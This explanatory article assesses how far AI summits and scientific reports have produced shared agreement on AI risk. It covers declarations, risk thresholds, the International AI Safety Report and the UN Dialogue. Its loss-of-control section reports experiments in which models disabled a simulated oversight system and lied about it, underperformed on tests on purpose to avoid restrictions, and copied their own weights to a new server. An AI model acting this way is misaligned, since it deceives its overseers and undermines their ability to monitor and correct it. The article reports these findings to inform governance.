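# Can international AI summits produce a shared assessment of AI risk, and how has expert consensus been measured?

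## What would it mean for governments to agree on the risks of AI?

At international AI summits, governments meet with AI companies and researchers to discuss how advanced artificial intelligence could benefit their countries and what could go wrong with it. The British government convened the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the series is known as the Bletchley process. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and the next is due in Geneva in June 2027. *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings in autumn 2024, described the goal of the process as largely voluntary agreement on how to assess and reduce AI risk, and on how to check what companies do about it.

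Two groups of scientists write reports for the same governments. One, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on AI's capabilities and risks that came out of the Bletchley meeting. The United Nations later set up the other, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The panel published its first report in July 2026.

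On the first day of the Bletchley Park summit, 28 countries and the European Union adopted a joint declaration. The UK government, which hosted the summit, described "a shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI" in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). But agreeing on risk can mean anything from admitting that a danger exists to forbidding a company to release a product because of it. Whether the summits have worked depends on how strong a commitment one counts as agreement.

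### Frontier AI and the main groups of risk

The summits have focused mostly on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can write text, produce computer code, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, whereas older AI usually did a single job, such as ranking search results. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, defined the frontier by comparison with the most advanced models of the day, so the systems it covers change as the technology advances. It also included narrower systems whose capabilities could cause harm. A government that endorsed a concern about frontier AI in 2023 was considering systems such as GPT-4, which are now far less capable than the leading models, and it may or may not hold the same view of their successors.

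In the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use means deliberately using AI to do harm, through fraud, blackmail, covert propaganda, cyberattacks, or work on biological and chemical weapons. Some of these uses are already common. The evidence is weaker for biological and chemical weapons, but several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop such weapons.

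A malfunction is harm that no user intended. Most malfunctions are mundane, such as invented facts or faulty code. The most extreme is loss of control, in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. According to Bengio and colleagues, this would require a system with the ability to undermine human oversight, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gave it the opportunity, such as one with access to computing infrastructure. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction.

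Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI across a society rather than from any one system. Bengio and colleagues cover two of them, the effects on jobs and on people's capacity to think and choose for themselves. The European Union's AI Act instead uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from the most capable models, so EU governments could interpret a joint statement on systemic risk differently from other governments.

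Any such list reflects a choice about what to include. The 2025 edition of the report also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition dropped them to focus on risks that arise at the frontier of AI. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who wrote one of its forewords, tied AI safety for India and the Global South to inclusion and called for fair access to computing power and data. A government that shares this view may consider exclusion from AI a risk in itself, and may find a list of weapons and runaway systems incomplete.

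### The parts of a risk assessment

An assessment of any one of these risks starts from a hazard, which Bengio and colleagues define as an event or activity that could cause harm. It then needs a likelihood (how probable the harm is over some period) and a severity (how bad the harm would be). Risk is the combination of the two. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

expected loss = probability of the harm × cost of the harm

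Suppose one kind of cyberattack has a 1-in-10 chance of happening in a given year and would cost $1 billion, while another has a 1-in-1,000 chance and would cost $100 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year in both cases. Few governments would treat the two alike, because a country that can absorb a $1 billion loss might struggle to recover from a $100 billion one. An assessment that reports only the expected loss therefore leaves out the separate estimates of probability and severity that officials need.

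The next part is the risk threshold, a stated level of capability or risk beyond which a system is intolerable without further safeguards. In principle, a government could set the threshold on the risk itself, as a maximum yearly probability of a given harm. Nobody can yet calculate such probabilities for AI with much confidence, so developers tend to set thresholds on what a model can do, and some regulators set them on how much computing power was used to train it. These stand-ins for risk can fail. For example, developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power while it works on an answer, which a threshold based on training does not count.

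Officials also have to decide what baseline to measure risk against. Some companies count only marginal risk, the risk that a new model adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Each model in a long series could add an acceptably small amount while the total risk kept rising.

The last element is the response, which is what someone does once a system crosses the threshold. Developers and regulators can write it down in advance as an if-then commitment, which requires a developer to take a stated step if its model reaches a stated ability.

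### Five levels of agreement

These parts form a five-level scale, devised for this reference rather than taken from any summit text. Evidence has its own level, between the hazard and the estimates, because two governments can interpret the same studies in the same way and still estimate different probabilities. The right-hand column illustrates each level with an invented statement about AI help with a cyberattack.

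| Level | What governments agree on | Part of the assessment | A statement they could all sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which risks exist | Hazard | AI can help people break into computer networks. |
| 2 | What the evidence shows | Grounds for the estimates | Criminals and state-backed groups already use AI in attacks, but nobody knows how many extra attacks result. |
| 3 | How likely and how severe the risks are | Likelihood and severity | There is a 1-in-10 chance that within two years an AI-assisted attack will close a region's hospitals for a week. |
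| 4 | What is intolerable | Threshold | A model that can break into a well-defended network without human help is intolerable without further safeguards. |
| 5 | What to do | Response | No developer may release such a model without checking the identity of its users. |

A shared risk assessment is a judgement that several governments accept as their own about what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. It covers the first three rows, but not common thresholds or common responses.

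It is easier for governments to agree that a hazard exists than to agree on what the evidence shows about it. The Bletchley signatories named cybersecurity as an area of special concern without committing to a view of how much AI helps an attacker. The evidence on that question is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. However, most tests measure isolated skills rather than a whole attack, and a system that placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level hacking competition solved none of the problems in a professional one. Some kinds of attack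 have become more frequent, but better detection may explain part of the increase.

Even if two governments accepted all of these findings, they would soon have to agree again on updated ones. Bengio and colleagues drew on research published before December 2025, so their statement that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world covers only the period before then.

To turn this evidence into a probability, a government also has to judge whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same tools, since software that finds a flaw for a thief can also find it for the owner, who might repair it first. Bengio and colleagues leave that question open. One health ministry might expect its hospitals to install repairs quickly and put the chance of the regional shutdown in the table at 1 in 100. Another, knowing how old its hospitals' software is, might put it at 1 in 10. Both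 could be right about their own countries without disagreeing about AI, and a single worldwide figure would hide the difference between them.

Governments that agreed on the probability of a harm could still disagree on the threshold, because a threshold expresses how much risk a society will accept and in return for what. A country that expects large economic gains from a new model may accept a 1-in-10 chance of harm that its neighbour finds outrageous. Better science cannot remove this disagreement, and Bengio and colleagues observe that acceptable thresholds may vary across regions. Diplomatic language can obscure it. At the Seoul summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but they left open where those thresholds would lie.

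Governments could also agree on a threshold and still respond differently. Defenders as well as attackers use tools that find flaws in software, so a government with a large security industry may worry that tight restrictions will take these tools away from the people who protect its networks. Identity checks also cannot work for open-weight models, whose developers publish the model's files for anyone to download, alter and run in private. The rule in the last row of the table would in effect ban open publication of models above the threshold, which would mostly hurt countries whose firms build or depend on open models. The companies that signed commitments at Seoul accepted a similar rule. The UK government reported that they promised to "not develop or deploy" a model if safeguards could not keep its risk below the threshold. However, each company sets its own threshold, and governments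 did not make the promise themselves.

Governments can agree on a policy before they agree on the risks. A government that fears fraud and a government that fears attacks on its power grid could both require developers to check who their users are, without discussing which danger is more likely. This kind of agreement may be easier for a summit to reach, but it is also easier to break. If the checks prove expensive, or new evidence removes one government's reason for wanting them, the two have no shared assessment of the risks to fall back on. The signatories at Bletchley Park instead undertook to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, while accepting that national policies might differ.

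### Agreement among whom?

Discussions of consensus on AI risk also conflate different groups. Researchers may agree with one another, governments may agree with one another, or governments may accept researchers' conclusions, and any of these can happen without the others.

Governments can agree to name a hazard, such as loss of control, even when experts disagree about how likely it is. The governments at Bletchley Park jointly named problems of control as a possible source of substantial risk. More than two years later, Bengio and colleagues found that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control still varied greatly.

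Experts can also agree on the risks when governments have not. Bengio and colleagues say their contributors largely agree on the core findings, including that current methods of managing the risks are improving but insufficient. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the report. Those experts gave only technical feedback, and the governments that nominated them remain free to ignore the findings. A disclaimer at the front says the contents do not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported the work.

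The word "governments" can also refer to different groups, so a claim that governments agreed at Seoul needs to specify which document they signed. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records that ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration on 21 May 2024, and that 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement the following day.

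Governments record their agreement in signed documents, but finding out whether experts agree requires asking them. Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking experts for judgements, often as probabilities, on questions where data are scarce. It ranges from a single questionnaire to the Delphi method, in which panel members answer several rounds of questions and may revise their answers after seeing those of the others.

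### Summits and scientific reports

| Name | Place | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 |
| AI Seoul Summit | Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 |
| *International AI Safety Report*, first edition | – | January 2025 |
| AI Action Summit | Paris | February 2025 |
| *International AI Safety Report*, second edition | – | February 2026 |
| India AI Impact Summit | New Delhi | February 2026 |
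| UN Scientific Panel, first report | – | July 2026 |
| Next summit | Geneva | June 2027 (planned) |

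## What have the AI summits agreed about risk?

Governments have adopted five main texts at the four AI summits so far, and technology companies signed a set of commitments alongside them. Governments have agreed in these texts that certain severe risks exist, but never on how likely those risks are. They also have not set a common threshold, although ministers at Seoul committed to working on one. The two most recent texts do not mention severe risk.

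| Text | Countries that signed | United States | United Kingdom | China | Level of agreement on severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1, with a plan to work on 2 |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | No severe risk named, but a plan to work on 2 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | 1 in detail, with a plan to work towards 4 |
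| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 | No | No | Yes | None; 1 on some other risks |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

The levels follow the five-step scale: which risks exist (1), what the evidence shows (2), how likely and severe the risks are (3), what is intolerable (4) and what to do (5).

### Bletchley: a warning of catastrophic harm

The Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK government, contains the strongest statement about harm that any of the summits has adopted. Its signatories saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most capable models. They thought this harm could come from deliberate misuse or from a model that does not act as people intend. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and warned that frontier AI might also amplify disinformation.

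Naming these hazards is agreement at level 1. The word "catastrophic" suggests some agreement at level 3, since it describes how bad the harm could be, but the signatories gave no probability or time period. Two governments can agree that the potential exists even if one puts the chance of a catastrophe this decade at 1 in 10 and the other at 1 in 10 million.

The signatories also undertook to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and keep it current as AI improved, which would bring them to level 2 if they fulfilled it. The main result is the *International AI Safety Report*. They expected to differ at the higher levels. The declaration allows for "classifications and categorisations of risk based on national circumstances", so two countries could sign it and then put the same model in different categories of danger. They promised to act on frontier risks only "as appropriate".

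Much of the declaration's value lies in who endorsed it. The United States, the United Kingdom and China all did, as did Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, though not Russia. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and China have not together endorsed any later statement about severe harm. But the declaration did not require any government to change a law or any company to delay a product, and governments can acknowledge a danger more easily when they do not have to act on it.

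### Seoul: a more precise list without China

At Seoul in May 2024, leaders and ministers adopted separate texts on consecutive days. The leaders represented the EU and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They described safety, innovation and inclusivity as interrelated goals and named no severe risk. In an annex, which the Australian government reproduces, they said that shared scientific assessments, including the *International AI Safety Report*, should help to "guide and align" their national policies where appropriate. No other summit text ties a common understanding of the evidence so directly to national policy.

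The ministers were more specific about danger. They recognised that a frontier system could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help people outside governments to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. They recognised the same of a system that could evade human oversight, whether by getting around its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying itself and adapting without a human's explicit permission. The Bletchley signatories had covered these ways of evading oversight with the phrase "unintended issues of control".

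The ministers' statement was still conditional, so it is a fuller version of level 1. The ministers agreed that a system with these abilities could be dangerous, without taking a view on whether any system had them or would have them soon. They also called for more data on highly "agentic" systems, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

China did not sign either text. Chinese officials, academics and companies attended the summit, and the UK government reported that they joined the discussions on safety, but it did not say why China had not signed. MLex (2024), a regulatory news service, also reported that China attended the ministerial meetings but was not part of the agreements. Brazil and Ireland, which had also joined at Bletchley, were missing from the signatories too, while Mexico and New Zealand were new. At least one Chinese company signed the separate company commitments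 the day before the ministers' statement, so Chinese attitudes to the Seoul agenda were more mixed than the list of governments that signed suggests.

### Paris and New Delhi: from safety to action and impact

The subject of the summits has changed, as their names show. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit. The Paris statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), lists six priorities, starting with wider access to AI. The word "safe" appears in the second, alongside adjectives such as open, inclusive and ethical. The other four are innovation without market concentration, jobs, environmental sustainability and international cooperation.

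The practical results followed the same priorities. Nine countries launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The participants welcomed an observatory on AI's use of energy, run with the International Energy Agency, and backed a network of observatories on AI and jobs. On safety, they commended the work at Bletchley Park and Seoul. They promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", roughly the reliability of the information people receive. The statement does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

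According to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), 58 countries signed the summit statement, including China, France and India, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. In his speech to the summit, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Counting both countries as opponents of the text hides the fact that Britain wanted more attention to one kind of severe risk, while the United States objected to the restrictions that such attention might bring.

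A year later all three powers endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. It covers seven themes: skills, access for social empowerment, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, science, the sharing of AI resources, and economic growth (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The words "risk", "harm" and "safety" do not appear. The passage closest to these topics calls for "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects" of AI and recognises the importance of voluntary, industry-led measures. That emphasis fits Vance's argument in Paris, which may help explain why the United States endorsed the declaration.

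The declaration creates no obligations. Endorsers "take note of" a charter for spreading AI more widely, a collection of successful uses of AI, guidance on retraining workers and a library of tools for building trusted systems, nearly all of which the declaration describes as voluntary. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". The declaration came out a day later than expected, with 88 endorsements. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, as IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported, and the ministry now lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The list includes Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel, as well as all 28 countries that joined at Bletchley except Nigeria and Türkiye.

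A text that 90 countries can accept will usually be less specific than one written for ten. But the number of countries explains only part of the change, because the 28 at Bletchley included the main rivals in AI and still accepted the word "catastrophic". The summits' hosts also chose different subjects.

There is a good case for that choice, because an assessment that ignored concerns about exclusion from AI and its benefits could hardly count as shared. Ethiopia, Fiji and Guyana, which had not taken part at Bletchley, endorsed the New Delhi text. Countries like these may well see exclusion from AI as a risk in itself. Fortune reported hopes that the summit would help middle powers stop a handful of American and Chinese companies from taking most of AI's benefits.

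The hosts in Paris and New Delhi could have widened the agenda and still kept a paragraph on severe risk. The Bletchley signatories had already covered both in one document, warning of catastrophic harm and calling for help for developing countries to build up their AI capacity. It is unclear whether the United States would have endorsed the New Delhi text if it had included such a paragraph.

### The promise to set thresholds

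The clearest loss from the change of subject was work that ministers had planned at Seoul. They intended to work with companies, civil society and academia to identify the point at which the risk from a frontier system "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could make a system that dangerous. The Australian government reproduces their statement. They aimed to develop proposals for consideration before the Paris summit, which opened less than nine months later.

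The UK government announced this as an agreement to develop "shared risk thresholds", but the ministers' own wording was weaker. They planned to collaborate and aimed to produce proposals for governments to consider, and they did not say that every country would use the same threshold. A government could have taken part in the whole process and rejected the result without breaking a commitment.

A severe risk is also different from an intolerable one. Governments that agreed a system was severely dangerous without safeguards would still have to decide which safeguards were good enough and what to do if the developer could not provide them. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, drew the same distinction when she said that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release their models, while countries would set thresholds where risks become severe. If the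 ministers had delivered everything they planned, they would have fallen just short of level 4.

Even that would have taken a lot of work. For the risk that a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, for example, governments would have to decide how much help is "meaningful". If researchers gave novices harmless laboratory tasks that call for similar skills, and 30% succeeded with the model while 20% succeeded with only a search engine, officials would still have to judge whether a gain of ten percentage points made the risk severe. They would also need a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, because the ministers defined the threshold by the risk without safeguards. For most leading models, only the developer can supply that version.

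The ministers listed other factors that governments might consider, such as how many people a system reaches, what larger system it is part of and how well its safeguards resist attack. Two governments could accept the same experimental result but set different thresholds because they weigh these factors differently.

The Paris summit's statement contained no threshold, no list of dangerous capabilities and no proposal for either. The signatories noted the "voluntary commitments" launched at earlier summits but set no new deadline for the governments' own work. The New Delhi Declaration does not address the subject. The ministers had promised only proposals for consideration, so officials may have exchanged drafts in private, but neither summit adopted any.

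Britain and the United States had both elected new governments since the Seoul summit, and neither country signed the Paris statement. China signed it but had never joined the Seoul promise. Neither text therefore included all the countries with the largest stake in frontier AI, and no government had an obvious duty to fulfil the promise.

Governments have not settled some of the preliminary steps either. In July 2026, more than two years after Seoul, Costa Rica's representative at a UN meeting on AI proposed that countries develop shared terminology and "comparable" classifications of risk before the following year's session, according to a UN transcript. Governments need something like these before they can compare thresholds. The Seoul ministers had hoped to have proposals for thresholds by February 2025.

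Companies made their own promise about thresholds the day before the ministers issued their statement, in the document that accompanies the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework with the thresholds at which it would consider risks intolerable and the steps it would take to stay below them. Details were due before the French summit. The companies also promised to hold back any system that safeguards could not keep below the threshold. With that promise, the commitments reach levels 4 and 5, but only for each company individually.

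Sixteen companies signed at first, and others had joined by 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. The UK government said the companies would set their thresholds with input from governments and from AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced systems.

Developers have set their own thresholds, but governments have not set any together. The commitments did not require companies to agree on a threshold, so one company could hold back a model while a competitor released a similar one, and both could say they had kept their commitments. A common threshold among governments would have prevented this, at least for companies in the countries that adopted it.

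### The UN Global Dialogue

The United Nations now has a forum that any member state can attend, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly established it by consensus in August 2025 to help governments share good practice and develop common approaches. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, just after the UN Scientific Panel published its first report. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports that more than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers.

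The outcome of the dialogue was a summary by its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia to the UN. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they observed "four areas of emerging convergence". These included AI's promise for development, its wide social and economic implications, and the gaps in computing power, data and skills that determine which countries can build and govern AI. The summary gives the co-chairs' impressions of what delegates said and, unlike the summit declarations, does not commit the United States, the United Kingdom or China to anything.

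Many of the dangers that speakers raised at the Dialogue were different from those in the Bletchley and Seoul texts. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for any future agreement to put safety first, especially children's safety, according to *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, spoke about sexual deepfakes, which mostly target women and girls. Swissinfo's *Le sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* reported that the Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking for some 40 countries, warned of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions. Governments can all say they support AI safety while having different hazards in mind, which is a level 1 disagreement about which risks belong in a shared assessment.

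Some participants wanted firmer language on severe risk. In CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups asked for the summary to include red lines, meaning outright prohibitions. Their list included AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, mass biometric surveillance, and systems that rate citizens by their behaviour. The first is a hazard from the Seoul statement, and the summits have treated the others as matters of human rights.

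Before the Dialogue, the UN ran six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a UN press release carried by EIN Presswire, governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means giving countries the skills, equipment and institutions to develop, use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first.

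The consultation does not show that governments worry less about AI risk than companies, academics and civil society groups do. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reproduced the question in its submission. Respondents could choose up to four themes from a list, and the question did not ask them to rank these. The theme that came "first" in a group was therefore presumably the one that the most members chose. If 80 of 100 governments chose capacity-building and 75 chose safety, capacity-building would come first even though three-quarters of the governments had asked for action on safety.

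The question was also about priorities for "urgent action and active engagement", not about which dangers are most likely or severe. A minister might regard an AI-assisted biological attack as a grave threat and still choose to train local engineers, because her government can pay for courses but has little influence over a model built in California. The safety option, "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI", could cover anything from a biased lending system to loss of control, so the groups that put it first were not necessarily endorsing the concerns of the Bletchley signatories.

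Still, the result matters for a shared assessment, because governments would have to accept that assessment as their own. A government without people who can test a model or review a study has to rely on another country's judgment of the risk. 王 and 陈 report that Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai and sits on the UN Scientific Panel, said at the Dialogue that countries of the Global South generally lack capacity in technical evaluation, safety auditing and standard-setting. He presented China as helping to fill the gap through the UN. Training people to evaluate AI systems would serve both priorities.

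Other forms of capacity-building would do less for agreement on risk. A new data centre may help a country's economy without moving its government closer to a shared estimate of the likelihood of a severe accident. If governments mostly want data centres and cheaper access to models, a forum that follows their priorities could succeed by its own standards without making progress on levels 2 and 3. The consultation did not establish which kind of help governments wanted.

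The UN's size is another difficulty. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Baerbock as saying that agreement among 193 member states is "almost impossible". In the same week, the UN launched a commission of political and business leaders with the practical task of expanding access to AI, building trust and narrowing digital divides. More than 500 of the submissions called for the Dialogue to continue, and its second session will take place in New York in May 2027.

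### What Geneva is planning to discuss

Switzerland will host the next summit in the Bletchley process a month later, on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and sets two priorities, using AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all and fostering its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Safety is more prominent than it was in New Delhi, but the second priority concerns the use of AI, whereas the Seoul ministers also covered how companies design and develop it. The published priorities do not mention severe risks or thresholds. The organisers say they have left the framework open so that they can respond to new developments.

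The Swiss government wants the summit to produce lasting partnerships, initiatives and "joint approaches", according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). It has put Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of achieving this. Rösti has said that Switzerland also hopes to establish stable processes for international dialogue, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). That could address one weakness of the series, which is that each host has been free to drop the previous host's work. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo.

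The budget is about 6 million Swiss francs, and Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reports that the organisers will save money by not holding a meeting of heads of state and government. The summit could still produce an agreement on severe risk, since ministers rather than leaders wrote the detailed statement at Seoul. A government that wanted to revive the work on thresholds could raise it at the consultations and preparatory events in the months before the summit.

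## Who writes the shared scientific reports, and which governments accept them?

The Bletchley signatories' promise to build a shared scientific understanding of AI has fared better than the later promise on thresholds. A version of the *International AI Safety Report* came out shortly before each of the next three summits, and the UN Scientific Panel added a broader assessment in July 2026. Because scientists control the wording of both, they can publish quickly and describe dangers that some governments would rather not discuss, but no government has to accept what they write.

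### From commission to publication

The governments at Bletchley Park asked for the *International AI Safety Report*, and the British government commissioned it, according to the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, provides the secretariat together with staff from Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. Bengio has chaired every edition and is ultimately responsible for the contents.

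For the 2026 edition he led more than 30 writers. The two lead writers were Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, France's national computing research institute. Many of the others worked at universities, and some at organisations that specialise in the dangers of advanced AI, such as Apollo Research and SaferAI. The writers sent early drafts to specialists in each subject, then sent a full draft to the government-nominated advisory panel, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society.

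These reviewers were likely to want different changes to the text. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Arvind Narayanan, who has argued for treating AI as a normal technology. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also commented, although the report covers risks from their products. The writers used the comments they found appropriate and kept full discretion over the text, so governments and companies could object to a sentence but not delete it.

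The series began with an interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), published in the month of the Seoul summit. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025, just before the Paris summit. AI then changed too fast for an annual report to keep up, so the team published two short updates that autumn, both by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) and both titled *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The October update covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and the November update covered safeguards and risk management.

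The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026. In it, Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour. A year earlier, the limit was under ten minutes.

### What a nomination commits a government to

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists one adviser nominated by each of 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. China is one of those countries, and a Chinese researcher also sat on the panel for the interim report and the 2025 edition. A Chinese expert has therefore reviewed the evidence on severe risks for every edition, although the Chinese government did not join the ministers at Seoul in naming those risks.

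Some nominees are much closer to their governments than others. Bengio records that, on the panel for the January 2025 edition, Canada's nominee was its chief science adviser and France's worked for the national office that coordinates AI policy. Australia and India chose university researchers. An official can report the findings directly to a minister, but an academic may find it easier to support a conclusion the minister dislikes.

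In either case, the nomination commits the government only to supplying someone to comment on the draft, and the nominee does not formally endorse the text. The disclaimer that distances governments from the contents also covers Bengio and every individual writer and adviser. The press release for the 2026 edition described the report as "backed by" the advisory panel, which readers could easily mistake for the backing of 29 governments.

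Nominating an expert still gives a government's officials someone in their own country who knows the report and can explain it to them. It also makes the report harder to dismiss as the work of foreigners with an agenda, because the government chose one of the people who checked it.

### How the 2026 edition handles loss of control

Loss of control is a good test of the method because the report's own advisers disagree about it. Bengio and colleagues do not choose between the experts who fear human extinction and those who find such outcomes implausible. The sceptics argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The writers trace the dispute to different expectations about the abilities, behaviour and uses of future systems. They cite several works for each position but do not estimate how many experts hold it,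 so a reader cannot tell how evenly the field is split.

They also give no probability for loss of control, which they describe as a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". They do use numbers on other subjects. For example, they cite an estimate that AI could affect the tasks in about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, and they include forecasts of AI capabilities developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. But nobody can calculate the rate of an event that has never happened, so a figure for loss of control would mostly have summarised opinion.

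The writers are more definite about the evidence. An AI system would need several abilities at once to escape human control, such as deceiving people, evading monitoring, working alone for long periods and copying itself to other computers. Researchers had seen simple versions of some of these in the laboratory:

- When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done.
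- Some models scored lower than usual on tests of their capabilities when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions.
- One model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, to a new server.

These experiments used artificial settings, and the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. They could not reliably complete real steps towards copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and they lost track of long tasks. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems they had reviewed could not cause a loss of control. They added that models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so good safety test results are less reassuring than they used to be.

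If governments adopted this section, they would reach level 2, agreement on what the evidence shows. They would also be partway to level 3, because they would agree on how bad the harm could be but not on how likely it is. Level 4 would still be a long way off. Bengio and colleagues write that it is still hard to say when a model would be likely enough to undermine control that mandatory safeguards would be justified.

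However, no group of governments has adopted the section. Their joint position on loss of control is still the level 1 warning in the Bletchley and Seoul texts, and the level 2 agreement is among the scientists.

### The United States withdraws its support

The United States backed the January 2025 edition, which named its Department of Commerce, but not the 2026 edition. When the 2026 edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one.

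The United States seems to have decided late to withhold its name from the report, which governments do not sign in the way they sign a summit declaration. In October and November 2025, Bengio and colleagues counted 30 countries on the advisory panel. By February 2026 there were 29, and the United States was not on the list.

The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment, so it is unclear whether American officials objected to the findings or to taking part in an international project. Later that month the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", as Common Dreams reported in *Bucking 'Huge Consensus' at India Summit, Trump Admin Opposes Global AI Guardrails* (2026). He was describing general American policy, and the report does not propose global governance. The United States also endorsed the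 New Delhi Declaration that month, so it was willing to support an international text on AI, at least one that did not mention risk.

The refusal made little difference to the science. Researchers at Princeton, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote parts of the report or advised on it, and the leading American developers reviewed it. The refusal matters more for a shared risk assessment, which needs the agreement of governments. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Kenyan or British ministers may accept every finding in the report, but they have no authority over a laboratory in California.

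### Would line-by-line approval help?

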